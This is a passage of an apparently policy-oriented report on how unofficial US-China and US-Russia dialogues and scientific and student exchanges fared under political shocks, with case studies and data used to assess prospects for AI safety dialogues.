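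In the same year, the Monterey Institute in California began a US-China conference on arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation, which it held until 2016. The State Department paid for it, so public funding cannot explain why the laboratory programme failed and the conference lasted. A conference of diplomats and academics gave spies less opportunity to steal secrets. The accusation against the laboratories also concerned the programme's own work, unlike a dispute over Taiwan, and a private programme that brought weapons scientists together might have ended just as quickly.

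### The nuclear dialogue of 2004 to 2019

The largest US-China case is a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons, which met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, alternating between Beijing and Hawaii. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, its American funder, spent about $5 million on it, or roughly $227,000 a meeting. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran it for most of that time. According to *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020), one of the two Chinese partners had links to the military and the other to the Foreign Ministry.

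The dialogue was private mainly in that nobody spoke officially. It grew from 29 participants at the first Beijing meeting to about 80 at the last, in August 2017, including officials and military officers (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro 2019). Officers from China's nuclear missile force stayed away in the early years, later sat silently against the wall, and eventually took seats at the table and presented papers.

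The dialogue withstood political shocks well for more than a decade. Santoro and Gromoll write that Beijing objected angrily to US arms sales to Taiwan, but that the meetings usually went ahead without much delay. China rarely cancelled or postponed one before 2018. Both men regularly took part and Santoro helped to organise the series, but their frankness about its failures makes this claim easier to believe.

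An official dialogue on the same subject was much more fragile. In April 2008 the two defence ministries held an experts' seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon and agreed to meet again. Later that year Washington approved arms sales to Taiwan, and China suspended military exchanges generally, including the second meeting, which never took place. The unofficial dialogue grew in 2009 and drew more senior participants. This is the closest comparison among these cases, because the subject, the countries and the shock were the same.

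But China had its own reasons for preferring unofficial talks. Chinese participants said that formal talks would turn adversarial and that Washington would press China to reveal more about its forces. Later they argued that official talks were unnecessary because the Track 1.5 dialogue was working so well. The arms sale may have given Beijing a convenient way out of a meeting it had never much wanted.

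### Who ended it

Both governments helped end the dialogue. In 2018 the Chinese side said it was not ready to host that autumn's meeting in Beijing, which Yao attributes to new US sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department and its head. The participants still met in Hawaii the following spring, but no officers from the missile force came. The US government paid for the dialogue, but its treatment of Chinese participants discouraged them from attending. They were finding it harder to get American visas, and airport officials had harassed several of them.

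The dialogue therefore lost substance before the meetings stopped. The Hawaii meeting in mid-2019 took place as usual, but the people who operated China's nuclear missiles were absent and the rest of the delegation was less senior than before.

When China did not commit to hosting in 2019 either, the American sponsor gave it until March 2020 to offer a date. China offered none, and the sponsor closed the series. This probably explains why Santoro and Gromoll say the US side suspended the dialogue in 2019, while Yao dates the formal end to March 2020.

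Besides the missed meetings, the Americans objected to China's refusal to hold official talks. Washington had always regarded the dialogue as a route to such talks, and for years it had warned China that it might withdraw its support if Beijing kept refusing them. In 2010 it declined to give the group a detailed briefing on its new nuclear policy and offered China an official one instead, which China turned down. By 2019 the Americans had lost patience, and the Pentagon could end the series because it was paying for it. A private foundation might have been content with a useful unofficial dialogue.

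The people involved kept talking after the money ran out. American and Chinese academics from the dialogue met in Beijing in the autumn of 2019. On 4 and 5 December, three other institutions, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and Pugwash, held a workshop on the same subject in Shanghai (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Sino-U.S. Nuclear Strategic Relationship and International Security*, 2019). Pugwash has brought scientists from rival countries together to discuss nuclear weapons since 1957. Some of those at the workshop thought US-China relations were at their lowest point in almost 50 years (Pugwash, 2019). In September 2020, a dozen experts from each country took part in an online review of the old dialogue.

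These meetings were smaller and less regular than the series they followed. The Express Tribune reported that semi-official discussions resumed after the pandemic on broader security and energy questions, and that only one meeting, in Shanghai, dealt with nuclear weapons in detail. Still, other institutions could invite many of the same kinds of people after the Pentagon stopped funding the earlier series, whereas no other body can replace a defence ministry that withdraws from official talks.

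### Russia after February 2022

Scientific contact with Russia shows that unofficial ties can break down when private institutions themselves want to end them. *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication* (Doel, 2025) reports that collaboration between American and Russian scientists persisted until Russia annexed Crimea and deteriorated quickly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. International forums have excluded Russian scientists, and some Western researchers have removed Russian colleagues' names from joint papers.

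American scientists had the same argument after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Some wanted to cut off their Soviet colleagues, and others thought it wrong to punish people for their government's actions. Most exchanges continued then, but this time those who favour isolation have prevailed. Doel suggests that scientists now have less to lose. During the Cold War, an exchange could give an American researcher data available nowhere else, but global research networks have since reduced the need for a Russian partner.

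Doel writes about research, and policy dialogues may have fared better. The National Academies describe CISAC's Russia dialogue as active, with topics including missile defence and space security, but they give no date for this description and mention no meetings. In research, at least, independence from the state did not protect ties with Russia, because many of the people who wanted to end them were scientists.

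### The cases side by side

The table lists each shock separately, because the same dialogue sometimes survived one and not another.

| Dialogue or exchange | Convener | Shock | What happened to meetings | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth Conference | Norman Cousins and the Soviet Peace Committee | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Session under way continued; only two more before 1971 | Participants, with both governments' tolerance |
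| Dartmouth Conference | American and Russian organisers | Annexation of Crimea, 2014 | Two full sessions in 2015 | Organisers, with both governments' tolerance |
| Academy exchanges with the Soviet Union | The two national academies | Sakharov's exile, January 1980 | Joint meetings suspended until 1985; individual visits continued | The American academy's council |
| CISAC and Soviet scientists | The two national academies | Afghanistan and Sakharov's exile | New dialogue began in 1981 | The American academy and the Soviet Central Committee |
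| Laboratory-to-laboratory programme | US and Chinese governments | Spying allegations, 1998 | Ended | US government |
| Nuclear Track 1.5 | Pacific Forum and Chinese partners | US arms sales to Taiwan, before 2018 | Usually went ahead with little delay | Both sides |
| Nuclear Track 1.5 | Pacific Forum and Chinese partners | US sanctions on Chinese military, 2018 | Two Beijing rounds missed; series ended by March 2020 | Chinese side, then the Pentagon |
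| US-Russian scientific contact | Many institutions | Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Sharp decline | Largely scientists and their institutions |

The shocks that did the most harm were closely related to the dialogue's subject or participants. Sakharov was a physicist and an associate of the academy, the Cox committee accused the laboratories themselves, and the 2018 sanctions targeted the Chinese military, which sent some of the most valuable participants to the nuclear meetings. Arms sales to Taiwan angered Beijing more broadly but left the participants free to travel. Similarly, sanctions on a company whose engineers attend an AI dialogue might damage it more than a naval collision would.

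### The dialogues that left no history

Any list like this overrepresents dialogues that survived. Dartmouth, Pugwash and CISAC are the usual examples of durable dialogue because they lasted long enough to celebrate anniversaries, keep archives and attract historians. A dialogue that met twice and then collapsed in a crisis may leave only a line in a foundation's annual report. This survivorship bias makes unofficial dialogue look more robust than it is.

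Studying only the dialogues that lasted can greatly overstate how often dialogues survive crises. Suppose 40 dialogues begin, and each of three crises ends half of those still running, leaving 20, then 10, then 5. A historian who studies only the five survivors would find that they came through all 15 of the crises they faced, a survival rate of 100%. But the full group faced 70 such tests (40, then 20, then 10) and passed 35 of them, a rate of 50%.

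The origins of the nuclear dialogue illustrate how informal talks that lead nowhere can go unrecorded. In 2002 Bates Gill, an American specialist on China, held an informal roundtable on nuclear issues in Beijing. Roberts, who took part in most of the later meetings, mentions the roundtable because the dialogue grew out of it. If it had led nowhere, people would have had little reason to record it. Yao gives only one sentence even to the Monterey conference, which ran for 18 years.

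Failures do enter the record when they are large or scandalous. The nuclear dialogue had 15 years of reports and a sponsor that wanted to know what it had paid for, while the laboratory programme became part of a spying controversy. The comparison with the official seminar of 2008 is useful, but it too has some bias. If that year's arms sales had also ended the unofficial dialogue, it would have lasted only four years, and few people would now cite it.

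The remedy is to list dialogues when they start and check on all of them later. Nobody did this during the Cold War. Concordia AI could start doing it for AI by naming the 12 dialogues it counts, so that researchers could check in five years how many were still meeting.

### Private status and government permission

The cases support the view that unofficial dialogues last when they are private and both governments tolerate them. None shows a dialogue continuing for long against either government's clear wishes. Dartmouth needed the Communist Party's approval to begin, and CISAC needed five votes in the Central Committee. The nuclear dialogue faltered when its Chinese hosts would no longer set a date. Esalen's organisers, who built their own exchanges in the 1980s without asking Washington, still needed Soviet partners who were free to take part.

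The Soviet leadership controlled who attended the nuclear dialogue and what they were to say. The US government has rarely had that much power over private citizens, but it can refuse visas to their guests and withdraw their funding, and it did some of both. An American convener with foundation money is therefore better protected at home than its Chinese partner, although the dialogue needs both.

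Private status still made a difference. In 2008 it probably helped the unofficial nuclear dialogue continue after China suspended the official one, since cancelling a meeting of people who don't represent a government sends a weak signal. It also allowed other institutions to step in after 2019. But members of an unofficial dialogue may themselves refuse to go, a danger that official talks do not face. The American academy's council refused in 1980, as many Western scientists have since 2022.

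An unofficial dialogue can fail in more ways than an official one because it depends on its funders and participants as well as the two governments. It still tends to outlast official dialogue in an ordinary crisis, because neither government gains much by stopping it. That advantage would shrink if a crisis were so severe that a government wanted to end all contact. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) describes recent Track II meetings between American and Chinese nuclear experts, so at least one such dialogue has continued, but neither government has yet tried to end them all at once.

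## What happens to ordinary scientific exchange when governments fall out?

Scientific exchange tends to shrink gradually, and so far it has not recovered when relations improved. Joint research and study abroad depend on many thousands of separate decisions by researchers, students and universities, not on an annual meeting that a government can cancel, so a quarrel between the United States and China rarely stops them outright. But the same people can decide, one at a time, that working with the other country is no longer worth the risk. These decisions show up in publication and enrolment records, so researchers can measure a decline in scientific exchange much better than a decline in confidential dialogues.

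### What a complete break did to science

The best measurements of what scientists lose come from the First World War. After 1914, scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers (Germany and its allies) lost track of each other's work. Journals arrived months late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the break by boycotting colleagues from the Central Powers for helping the war effort.

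*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) reports that after the First World War began in 1914, the share of citations that went to recent research from the opposing camp, relative to research from home, fell by about 85%. Citations to the other camp's pre-war papers did not fall disproportionately, so most scientists had probably stopped hearing about the new work rather than refused to cite the enemy out of spite. The paper uses newly compiled censuses of the world's university scientists for 1900 and 1914, along with papers from 160 leading journals, Nobel Prize nominations and the text of more than 2.5 million US patents.

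The estimate of the damage comes from comparing scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from home, such as American biologists. The biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the other camp also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The most productive scientists lost far more output than the rest.

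War disrupts science in many other ways, and Iaria and colleagues tested whether several of them could explain the results. The results held when they allowed for changes specific to each camp and field, and when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons. They also found no sign in more than 6,500 obituaries that the affected scientists had died at a higher rate.

The 30% loss is probably far more than US-China tensions would cause today, because an AI researcher can read a Chinese paper on the day it appears online, while a biochemist in 1915 had to wait for a journal to arrive. However, Iaria and colleagues point out that the difficulty now is finding the most important research among millions of papers, and contacts abroad can help with that.

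### Investigations on the American side

The recent decline began with two US government programmes. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, wrote to American institutions about foreign interference and started investigating scientists' foreign ties. That November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, which it ended in February 2022 after protests, according to Technology Times. Neither programme banned joint research. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), an editorial by the editor of the *Science* journals, argued that the campaign had found very little evidence of stolen trade secrets.

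*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used two large publication databases to measure how the NIH investigations affected American scientists. A working-paper version covered more than 113,000 life scientists from 2015 to 2021, all of whom had foreign co-authors. Some had worked with scientists in China and the rest with scientists in other countries, so a general downturn in American science should have affected both groups.

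After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese co-authors fell behind, especially on measures that included citations. ABC 17 News reported before the study was published that their citation impact fell by 10%. The decline was larger in fields with more NIH money and more US-China collaboration, as one would expect if the investigations caused it.

The pandemic makes this result harder to interpret. It began less than two years after the NIH letter, and China's long border closures would have hurt joint projects anyway. But *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI, notes that in the more affected fields both countries were already publishing less in 2019, relative to the rest of the world. The result also may not apply to AI, because many AI researchers depend on companies or other agencies for funding, whereas an American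 biologist who loses NIH funding may have to close a laboratory.

### The effect on Chinese researchers

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese research hinge on US co-authors?*, used Scopus, another publication database, to study the Chinese side of these partnerships. They counted Chinese researchers as exposed to the China Initiative if they had worked with Americans before it began. The Initiative made joint projects harder to administer and fund. Afterwards, the exposed researchers turned away from American co-authors and towards more basic research. A 2024 version of the paper reports that the average quality of these researchers' publications and co-authors fell.

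This comparison works only if the exposed researchers would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. That is uncertain, because people with American partners probably also travelled more and so lost more when the pandemic closed borders. Aghion and colleagues are also still revising the paper and have since retitled it. But the direction of their result matches that of a separate study by Geng, Wu and Chen. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) summarises that study, which linked the Initiative to a substantial fall in US-China co-authorship and some loss of Chinese collaboration with other Western countries.

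### Joint papers on AI

The US-China research partnership in AI seems to have peaked in 2019. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney concluded this after analysing 1.4 million publications over 25 years, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). She sees research networks splitting into one cluster around China and another around the United States. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, gives the same peak year for critical technologies in general, but adds that the United States is still China's largest research partner.

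Another measure suggests a later peak. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the number of joint US-China AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, though it grew by only 2.1% in the final year. The two findings are compatible if Zhang's peak refers to the share of joint papers rather than their number.

The share of Chinese papers written with Americans can be misleading, because China publishes so much more than it used to. It produced less than 5% of the world's AI publications in 2000 and nearly 36% in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). Suppose Chinese researchers publish 10,000 papers one year, 1,000 of them with Americans, and later publish 20,000, 1,200 of them with Americans. The joint share has fallen from 10%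 to 6%, even though the number of joint papers has risen.

Growth in China's output does not explain everything, however. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* attributes a fall in the international share of machine-learning research between 2020 and 2024 partly to less US-China work. Language models may also have contributed. In the journal *PLOS ONE*, the odds that a first author from a non-English-speaking background had a native English-speaking co-author were 36% lower in 2025 than in 2019. *Changes in Manuscript Length* suggests that language models now do some of these co-authors' drafting and editing. If so, some of the lost partnerships involved only limited scientific exchange.

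### Students, scholars and visas

Student numbers have fallen for longer and more clearly. The main source for these figures is Open Doors, an annual count by the Institute of International Education (IIE), an American non-profit.

| Measure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese students in the United States, 2025/26 | 254,458 | Down 4.3% in a year and 31.7% from the peak |
| Undergraduates among them | 74,594 | Down 5.5% in a year and 49.9% from the peak |
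| Graduate students among them | 114,043 | Down 5.1% in a year |
| US student visas issued to Chinese citizens, May to August 2025 | 40,034 | Down 34% from the same months of 2024 |
| Chinese scholars at US institutions, 2024/25 | 25,983 | Up 11% in a year |

The student figures are from Childs (2026), *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year*, and the Hindustan Times article *India remains top source of international students in US, but numbers drop*. The comparisons with the peak are from the Chinese business site Huxiu, which notes that the total has fallen six years in a row. Caixin reported the visa figures.

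The total has fallen much less than new visas because most students stay for several years and count toward it each year. A summer with fewer new visas therefore lowers the total until that year's class would have graduated. In a survey covering all nationalities, 809 colleges reported 15% fewer new foreign students in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, according to Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26*.

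The quarrel with China explains only part of this. US student visas fell by 28% for Chinese students in 2025 but by 56.6% for Indian students (Alexander, 2026, *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025*). American immigration policy has become stricter for everyone. Since June 2025, for example, applicants for student and exchange visas have had to make their social media profiles public (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Arrivals of Indian students in US on visa plunge by 39%*).

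Two figures are more encouraging for AI. A rising share of Chinese students in the United States, now 23.3%, study mathematics and computing, so these subjects have probably lost fewer students than the overall decline suggests. IIE's *2025 International Scholars Annual Data Release* (2026) reports an increase in the number of Chinese scholars, who include postdoctoral and visiting researchers. Part of that increase is probably recovery from the pandemic. The count ended in June 2025, just as the new visa rules arrived, so the next one will be a better test.

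### How individuals withdraw

A small change in perceived risk can end a partnership because a researcher usually gains modestly from a joint project but could lose a career over it. Suppose an American computer scientist values a project with a laboratory in Beijing at 3 points, the burden of paperwork at minus 1, and an investigation that ended her career at minus 300. If she puts the chance of such an investigation at 1 in 300, her expected loss from it is 1 point, and the project is worth doing. Then the authorities investigate a colleague at a nearby university, and she revises the chance to 1 in 100. Her expected loss rises to 3 points, which together with the paperwork outweighs the project's value, so she withdraws, telling the laboratory that she is too busy this year.

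A researcher may drop a joint project with a partner in Beijing even though nobody ordered her to stop. The only public sign will be that no paper appears two years later. Her partner weighs the risks separately, and either of them can end the project. If each independently has an 80% chance of continuing, the chance that both do is 64%.

Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said that everyone "tends to overreact" to be safe. He limits contact with Chinese colleagues even though all his research is public, and his department now struggles to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. ABC 17 News reported on a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, many of whom had considered leaving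 the country or no longer applying for federal grants.

These accounts come from people with reason to object to the policies, and the most frightened may be the most willing to talk. But in their interviews, Jia and colleagues also found scientists reluctant to start or continue work with China, which would help explain the decline they measured.

### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 a mistake by conference organisers showed how quickly such caution can spread. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most important meetings in AI research, belongs to a California foundation. On 23 March the organisers stated in a handbook that they could not accept papers from sanctioned institutions, and linked to a broad US government database of sanctioned entities. The rule appeared to exclude Huawei and SenseTime, among others. The Star's *China tech groups call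 for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) also named the drone maker DJI and the chipmaker SMIC.

Chinese scientific societies responded within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or work for it, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. The Chinese Association of Automation did the same the next day.

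On 27 March the organisers reversed the policy and apologised. NeurIPS (2026) said that the database covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. By this account, US law had never required the exclusion.

The conference had corrected its mistake in four days. The computer federation accepted the explanation, according to Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference*, but the influential national China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) did not. It had stopped funding Chinese scholars to attend and announced that papers accepted in 2026 would not count in its evaluations. The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept to this position. One Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences said many of his peers would not submit papers because they feared that others would judge it "politically incorrect"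 and that their careers would suffer.

The dispute also suggests that China has less to lose from such a break than it once did. In 2025 Chinese institutions presented more papers at NeurIPS than American institutions did, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. After the dispute, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive. This year's NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December, and no public count yet exists of how many Chinese researchers stayed away.

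### No date for a return

Official talks stop and restart on particular dates. China suspended climate talks in August 2022, for example, and agreed 101 days later to resume them. Research partnerships don't restart this way, because officials can't order thousands of people to feel safe again. The China Initiative ended in early 2022, but four years later Ren still saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. *Pandora's Box* reports that six years into the investigations, Monica Bertagnolli, then director of the NIH, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers and promised to repair relationships.

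Official support has not been enough to sustain exchange either. Trump said in 2025 that he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students to American universities, according to Steptoe's *Declining International Student Flows and American Soft Power*. The number of Chinese students then fell to well under half of that. The 1979 science agreement was in force when joint research peaked and for years afterwards, but it did not prevent the decline.

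Scientific exchange has still been more continuous than official dialogue. American and Chinese scientists kept publishing together throughout the 859 days when their governments held no AI talks. But exchange is harder to restore once it is lost. A government can send the same delegation when official talks resume, while a student who went to Singapore instead of Stanford is unlikely to start again in California just because relations have improved.

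### Who will be available for a safety dialogue

An AI safety dialogue needs only 20 to 40 people a round, so there will be enough people to attend even as student numbers fall. It is harder to find participants who understand the most advanced systems, know how the other country's researchers think and can attend without endangering their careers. Scientists of Chinese descent in the United States often have the language and contacts these meetings need, and they were prominent among those who felt targeted by the investigations.

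Employees of leading AI companies also face risks. In early 2026 Chinese regulators barred two executives of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while reviewing its sale to Meta, according to The News' *China boycotts global AI conference following restrictions from US-sanctioned research entities*. That case concerned a business deal, but an engineer at a similar company might hesitate to accept an invitation to discuss AI safety in Venice.

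The effect on dialogues will probably also be slow to appear. The senior scientists who attend today mostly built their careers while US-China exchange was growing. A doctoral student who begins in 2026 may need ten or fifteen years to become as senior, so conveners may not feel the full loss until the late 2030s. Even if relations improved sharply next year, the scientists who did not meet earlier in their careers would still lack those ties.

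## Do cultural and scientific ties need independence from the state?

Cultural and scientific ties do not always need independence from the state. Some exchanges have lasted for decades with government sponsorship, and politics destroyed at least one respected private institute. Independence is most useful as insurance, because a single government decision is less likely to close both an independent exchange and the official talks. The exchange may then still be open when people most need it.

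### The argument for independence

People who favour independence usually argue that a government that runs an exchange can cancel it as a protest, just as it can cancel official talks. They add that an exchange loses credibility if people abroad see it as a government's instrument, and that the host country then has a reason to shut it down. Cultural and scientific ties therefore, they conclude, need some independence from the state to last.

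Writers on several kinds of exchange have made parts of the case for independence from the state. On cultural diplomacy, the political scientist Joseph Nye, who coined the term "soft power", argued that people rarely believe government propaganda and that much of America's appeal comes from its universities, foundations and films. Many American scientists wanted their exchanges with the Soviet academy in 1959 to be largely free of government interference, but they did not get their wish. *China's 50,000-Youth Initiative and the New Politics of China-US Exchange* (2026) accepts that sponsored student visits keep contact alive, but advises schools to "ask questions about the intentions behind the visits". The Filipino political scientist Herman Kraft wanted Track II to work "with as little constraint from government interests as possible". His article, *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track 2 Diplomacy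 in Southeast Asia* (Kraft, 2000), is also the best-known account of the drawbacks of independence.

A government that can close its own exchange may not want to, so it does not follow that lasting ties need independence from the state. The US-China science agreement is a counterexample, since it is government-run and stayed in force through four crises between 1989 and 2022. Independence could still improve a tie's chances of lasting.

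### Five things to check

Independence has at least five parts, and an exchange can have some without the others. Several examples in the table come from two networks that Kraft studied. The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) links research institutes from around the Pacific, and ASEAN-ISIS links institutes in Southeast Asia.

| Part | Question to ask | A case where an outsider or a partner had the power |
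|---|---|---|
| Money | Who could end the exchange by refusing to pay? | The Pentagon closed the US-China nuclear dialogue in 2020 |
| Choice of participants | Who can strike out a name? | CSCAP's Chinese members set conditions that included a pre-approved list of Taiwanese scholars |
| Agenda | Who can rule out a subject? | China joined CSCAP on condition that members never discussed Taiwan |
| Permission to travel | Who can keep someone at home? | Chinese regulators barred two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country in 2026 |
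| Freedom to publish | Who can block a statement? | Some ASEAN-ISIS members blocked a statement on the 1997 coup in Cambodia |

Accepting China's conditions was a serious loss for CSCAP. Its founders had thought an unofficial forum would be a safe place to discuss Taiwan with China, but they gave up the subject to get China to attend. The Cambodian case was milder. Members who opposed the statement argued that it interfered in another country's affairs, and the network never issued it, but Kraft reports that copies still reached some of the region's foreign ministers.

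Conveners who call a dialogue independent tend to stress its funding, perhaps because that is the easiest part of independence to arrange. But even a dialogue with private funding and complete freedom to publish cannot meet if one government stops participants from attending.

### The end of Fulbright in China

The Fulbright Program, which the US State Department has sponsored since 1946, pays for American scholars and students to work abroad and for foreign ones to come to the United States. On 14 July 2020 President Trump ended exchanges in both directions with China and Hong Kong. His order, published in the Federal Register as *The President's Executive Order on Hong Kong Normalization* (2020), responded to the national security law that China had imposed on Hong Kong. Ending Fulbright was the ninth of twelve actions it assigned to government agencies, listed between items on a scientific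 agreement about earth and space data and a tax exemption for shipping. The order contained no criticism of the programme itself.

More than 50 Americans had already won Fulbright awards for China and Hong Kong for 2020–21, according to The China Project's *Fulbrighters speak out against cancellation of China program*. The State Department told them by email that the exchange "will not operate" but that they could apply to go to other countries, the South China Morning Post's *US-China relations* reported. Two days after the order, the board of the Association for Asian Studies (2020) called it "extremely short-sighted".

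This is what the argument for independence predicts. The American government was angry about something unrelated to academic exchange and cancelled a programme it could stop quickly and publicly. The pandemic had also made the gesture less disruptive, because few scholars could have travelled to China that autumn anyway.

However, the programme has stayed closed much longer than a protest would require. Trump and Xi have since met several times and restarted talks on AI, but in October 2026 Kevin Chen, a researcher in Singapore, still described Fulbright in China as terminated. In *China opens door to 100,000 American students*, he attributes the decision partly to the Hong Kong law. The risk that China might detain participants now also helps to keep the programme closed, according to Rosie Levine and Rush Doshi in the Council on Foreign Relations' *America Is Losing the Ability to Train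 Tomorrow's China Experts* (2026). They write that several other US government programmes for studying in mainland China, including the Boren Awards and the Critical Language Scholarship, are also suspended.

Official talks restart more easily because the other government usually wants them and can offer something in return. Nobody could bargain like that for the Fulbright program with China. Its main beneficiaries were scholars, and a president who revived it would get little credit and be blamed if China arrested a participant.

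Fulbright also shows how a state programme can lose control over who takes part. The president appoints the 12-member board that sets the programme's policies, and 11 of its members resigned on 11 June 2025. According to KEYT's *Cal Poly Professors Receive Prestigious Fulbright Awards for International Educational Projects* (2026), the administration had proposed cutting the programme's funding by 93%, rejected a "substantial number" of that year's recipients and begun reviewing 1,200 foreign scholars, a review the board considered unauthorised. The board existed partly to keep politics out of such choices, but its members could do little except resign when the administration ignored it.

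### The Confucius Institutes

In 2004 the Chinese government began setting up Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture, in foreign universities. An agency linked to China's education ministry supplied money, teachers and textbooks, while the host universities provided rooms and shared the costs. In 2014 the American Association of University Professors urged universities to close the institutes or renegotiate their contracts because it regarded them as an arm of the Chinese state.

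The US Government Accountability Office counted about 100 Confucius Institutes at American universities in 2019 and fewer than five by 2023. The universities, not China, closed them, many after a 2018 law denied certain Pentagon language grants to universities that hosted one. In 2020 Beijing transferred the institutes' brand to a new, nominally non-governmental foundation, but the closures continued.

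The institutes' history supports the claim that an exchange suffers when people see it as a state's instrument. It also suggests that distrust alone does damage slowly. Professors had criticised the institutes for years while most universities kept them, and the number collapsed only after Congress put universities' other funding at risk. The new foundation did not help, probably because critics could not check whether it was independent, and by then few American politicians wanted to find out.

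### Fifty thousand young Americans

Xi Jinping's invitation to young Americans is the best evidence against the argument that cultural and scientific ties need independence from the state, because a state-run exchange grew while US-China relations were very bad. In November 2023 Xi announced that China would invite 50,000 young Americans to visit or study over five years. Two organisations close to the Chinese state, the All-China Youth Federation and the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries, set up a programme to carry this out, according to the Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *American Youths Visit Beijing* (2024). China also created a scholarship for short courses, exchanges and internships.

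Xinhua's *Young people nurture bonds through sustained Sino-U.S. exchanges* (2026) reported that more than 42,000 visitors from over 500 American schools and institutions had come to China by December 2025. In May 2026, China announced that it had passed its target of 50,000 two and a half years early. In between, the two countries had fought a tariff war and a dispute over rare earths. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi invited another 100,000 over the next five years, according to Business Standard's *Xi Jinping invites 100,000 young Americans for exchanges, study in China*. The Chinese state could have cancelled the visits at any time, but it wanted them to continue, and its support sustained them through a trade war that might have frightened off a private organiser.

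The figures come from the Chinese government and its news agency, and no independent count has been published. They also give little indication of what the visitors learned. The total includes summer camps and sports competitions as well as degree study, according to Xinhua's *Over 50,000 U.S. youth visit China for exchanges, study since 2023* (2026). Meanwhile, Chen reports that the number of Americans studying in China has fallen from nearly 15,000 around 2012 to fewer than 2,000 in 2026.

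By a rough estimate, the visits replace less than a fifth of the time that American students no longer spend in China. If the average visit lasts two weeks, 20,000 American visitors a year spend 280,000 days there. If each of the roughly 13,000 missing students would have stayed for one semester of 120 days, the loss is 1.56 million days a year. The lengths of stay are guesses, but the visits would have to average more than eleven weeks to fill the gap.

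China is also fairly open about its purpose. Xinhua's *Chinese initiative gives fresh momentum to China-U.S. youth exchanges* (2026) describes the aim as encouraging young Americans to learn about China "as it really is". *Xi Jinping Replies to Letter from Chinese and U.S. Students* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that students who had sailed from Hong Kong to Shanghai wrote to thank Xi for the initiative, and that he hoped in his reply that more young people would act as "envoys of friendship". American schools have sent students anyway. But Congress once tolerated the Confucius Institutes too, and a future Congress could decide that schools that accept Chinese hospitality should lose federal funding.

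Private organisers also take part in the initiative. David Chong, who founded the U.S.-China Youth and Student Exchange Association, told Xinhua that the initiative had created a stable long-term platform for exchange. Although his association is private, its trips under the initiative would presumably stop along with everyone else's if Beijing stopped welcoming participants.

### A private exchange that continued and one that did not

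The Hopkins-Nanjing Center has taught American and Chinese students together in Nanjing since 1986. Johns Hopkins, a private American university, runs it with Nanjing University, a public Chinese one. Because the US government did not run the centre, the 2020 order that ended Fulbright in China did not close it. Nanjing University describes the centre as playing "a vital role" in youth exchanges after Xi's 2023 invitation, so it was still active more than three years later.

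This is modest evidence for independence. The description comes from one of the two partners and gives no enrolment figures. The centre is private only on the American side, and the Chinese partner presents its work as part of Xi's initiative. Being independent in the US protected the centre from Washington, but it stayed open in China because Beijing approved of it.

The Institute of Pacific Relations had more of the independence that the argument recommends, but it still failed. Business, academic and social leaders from both sides of the Pacific founded it in 1925 to improve relations between their countries. Its national councils funded it privately, serving officials played no active part, and its mandate was to avoid current political problems. According to Job's *Track 2 Diplomacy* (2003), it fell victim to the anti-communist politics of the McCarthy era in the United States and closed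 in 1960.

Job concludes from its fate that privileged access to decision-makers can become a liability when the political climate changes, and that an elite institution is vulnerable without wider public support. AI dialogues are vulnerable in the same way. They are small, private and full of prominent people, so they are easy to describe as a secret arrangement with a rival, and hardly anyone outside the field knows enough about them to dispute that description.

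### Kraft's autonomy dilemma

Independence also reduces influence. Kraft used the term "autonomy dilemma" for the problem that closeness to government gives an unofficial dialogue influence but makes it less free to criticise. The ASEAN-ISIS network had consulted Southeast Asia's foreign ministers every year since 1993, and its recommendation helped bring about the ASEAN Regional Forum, where governments discuss security. Its members also had access to information that outsiders lacked. In return, the network tended to discuss security as governments defined it and to avoid embarrassing them.

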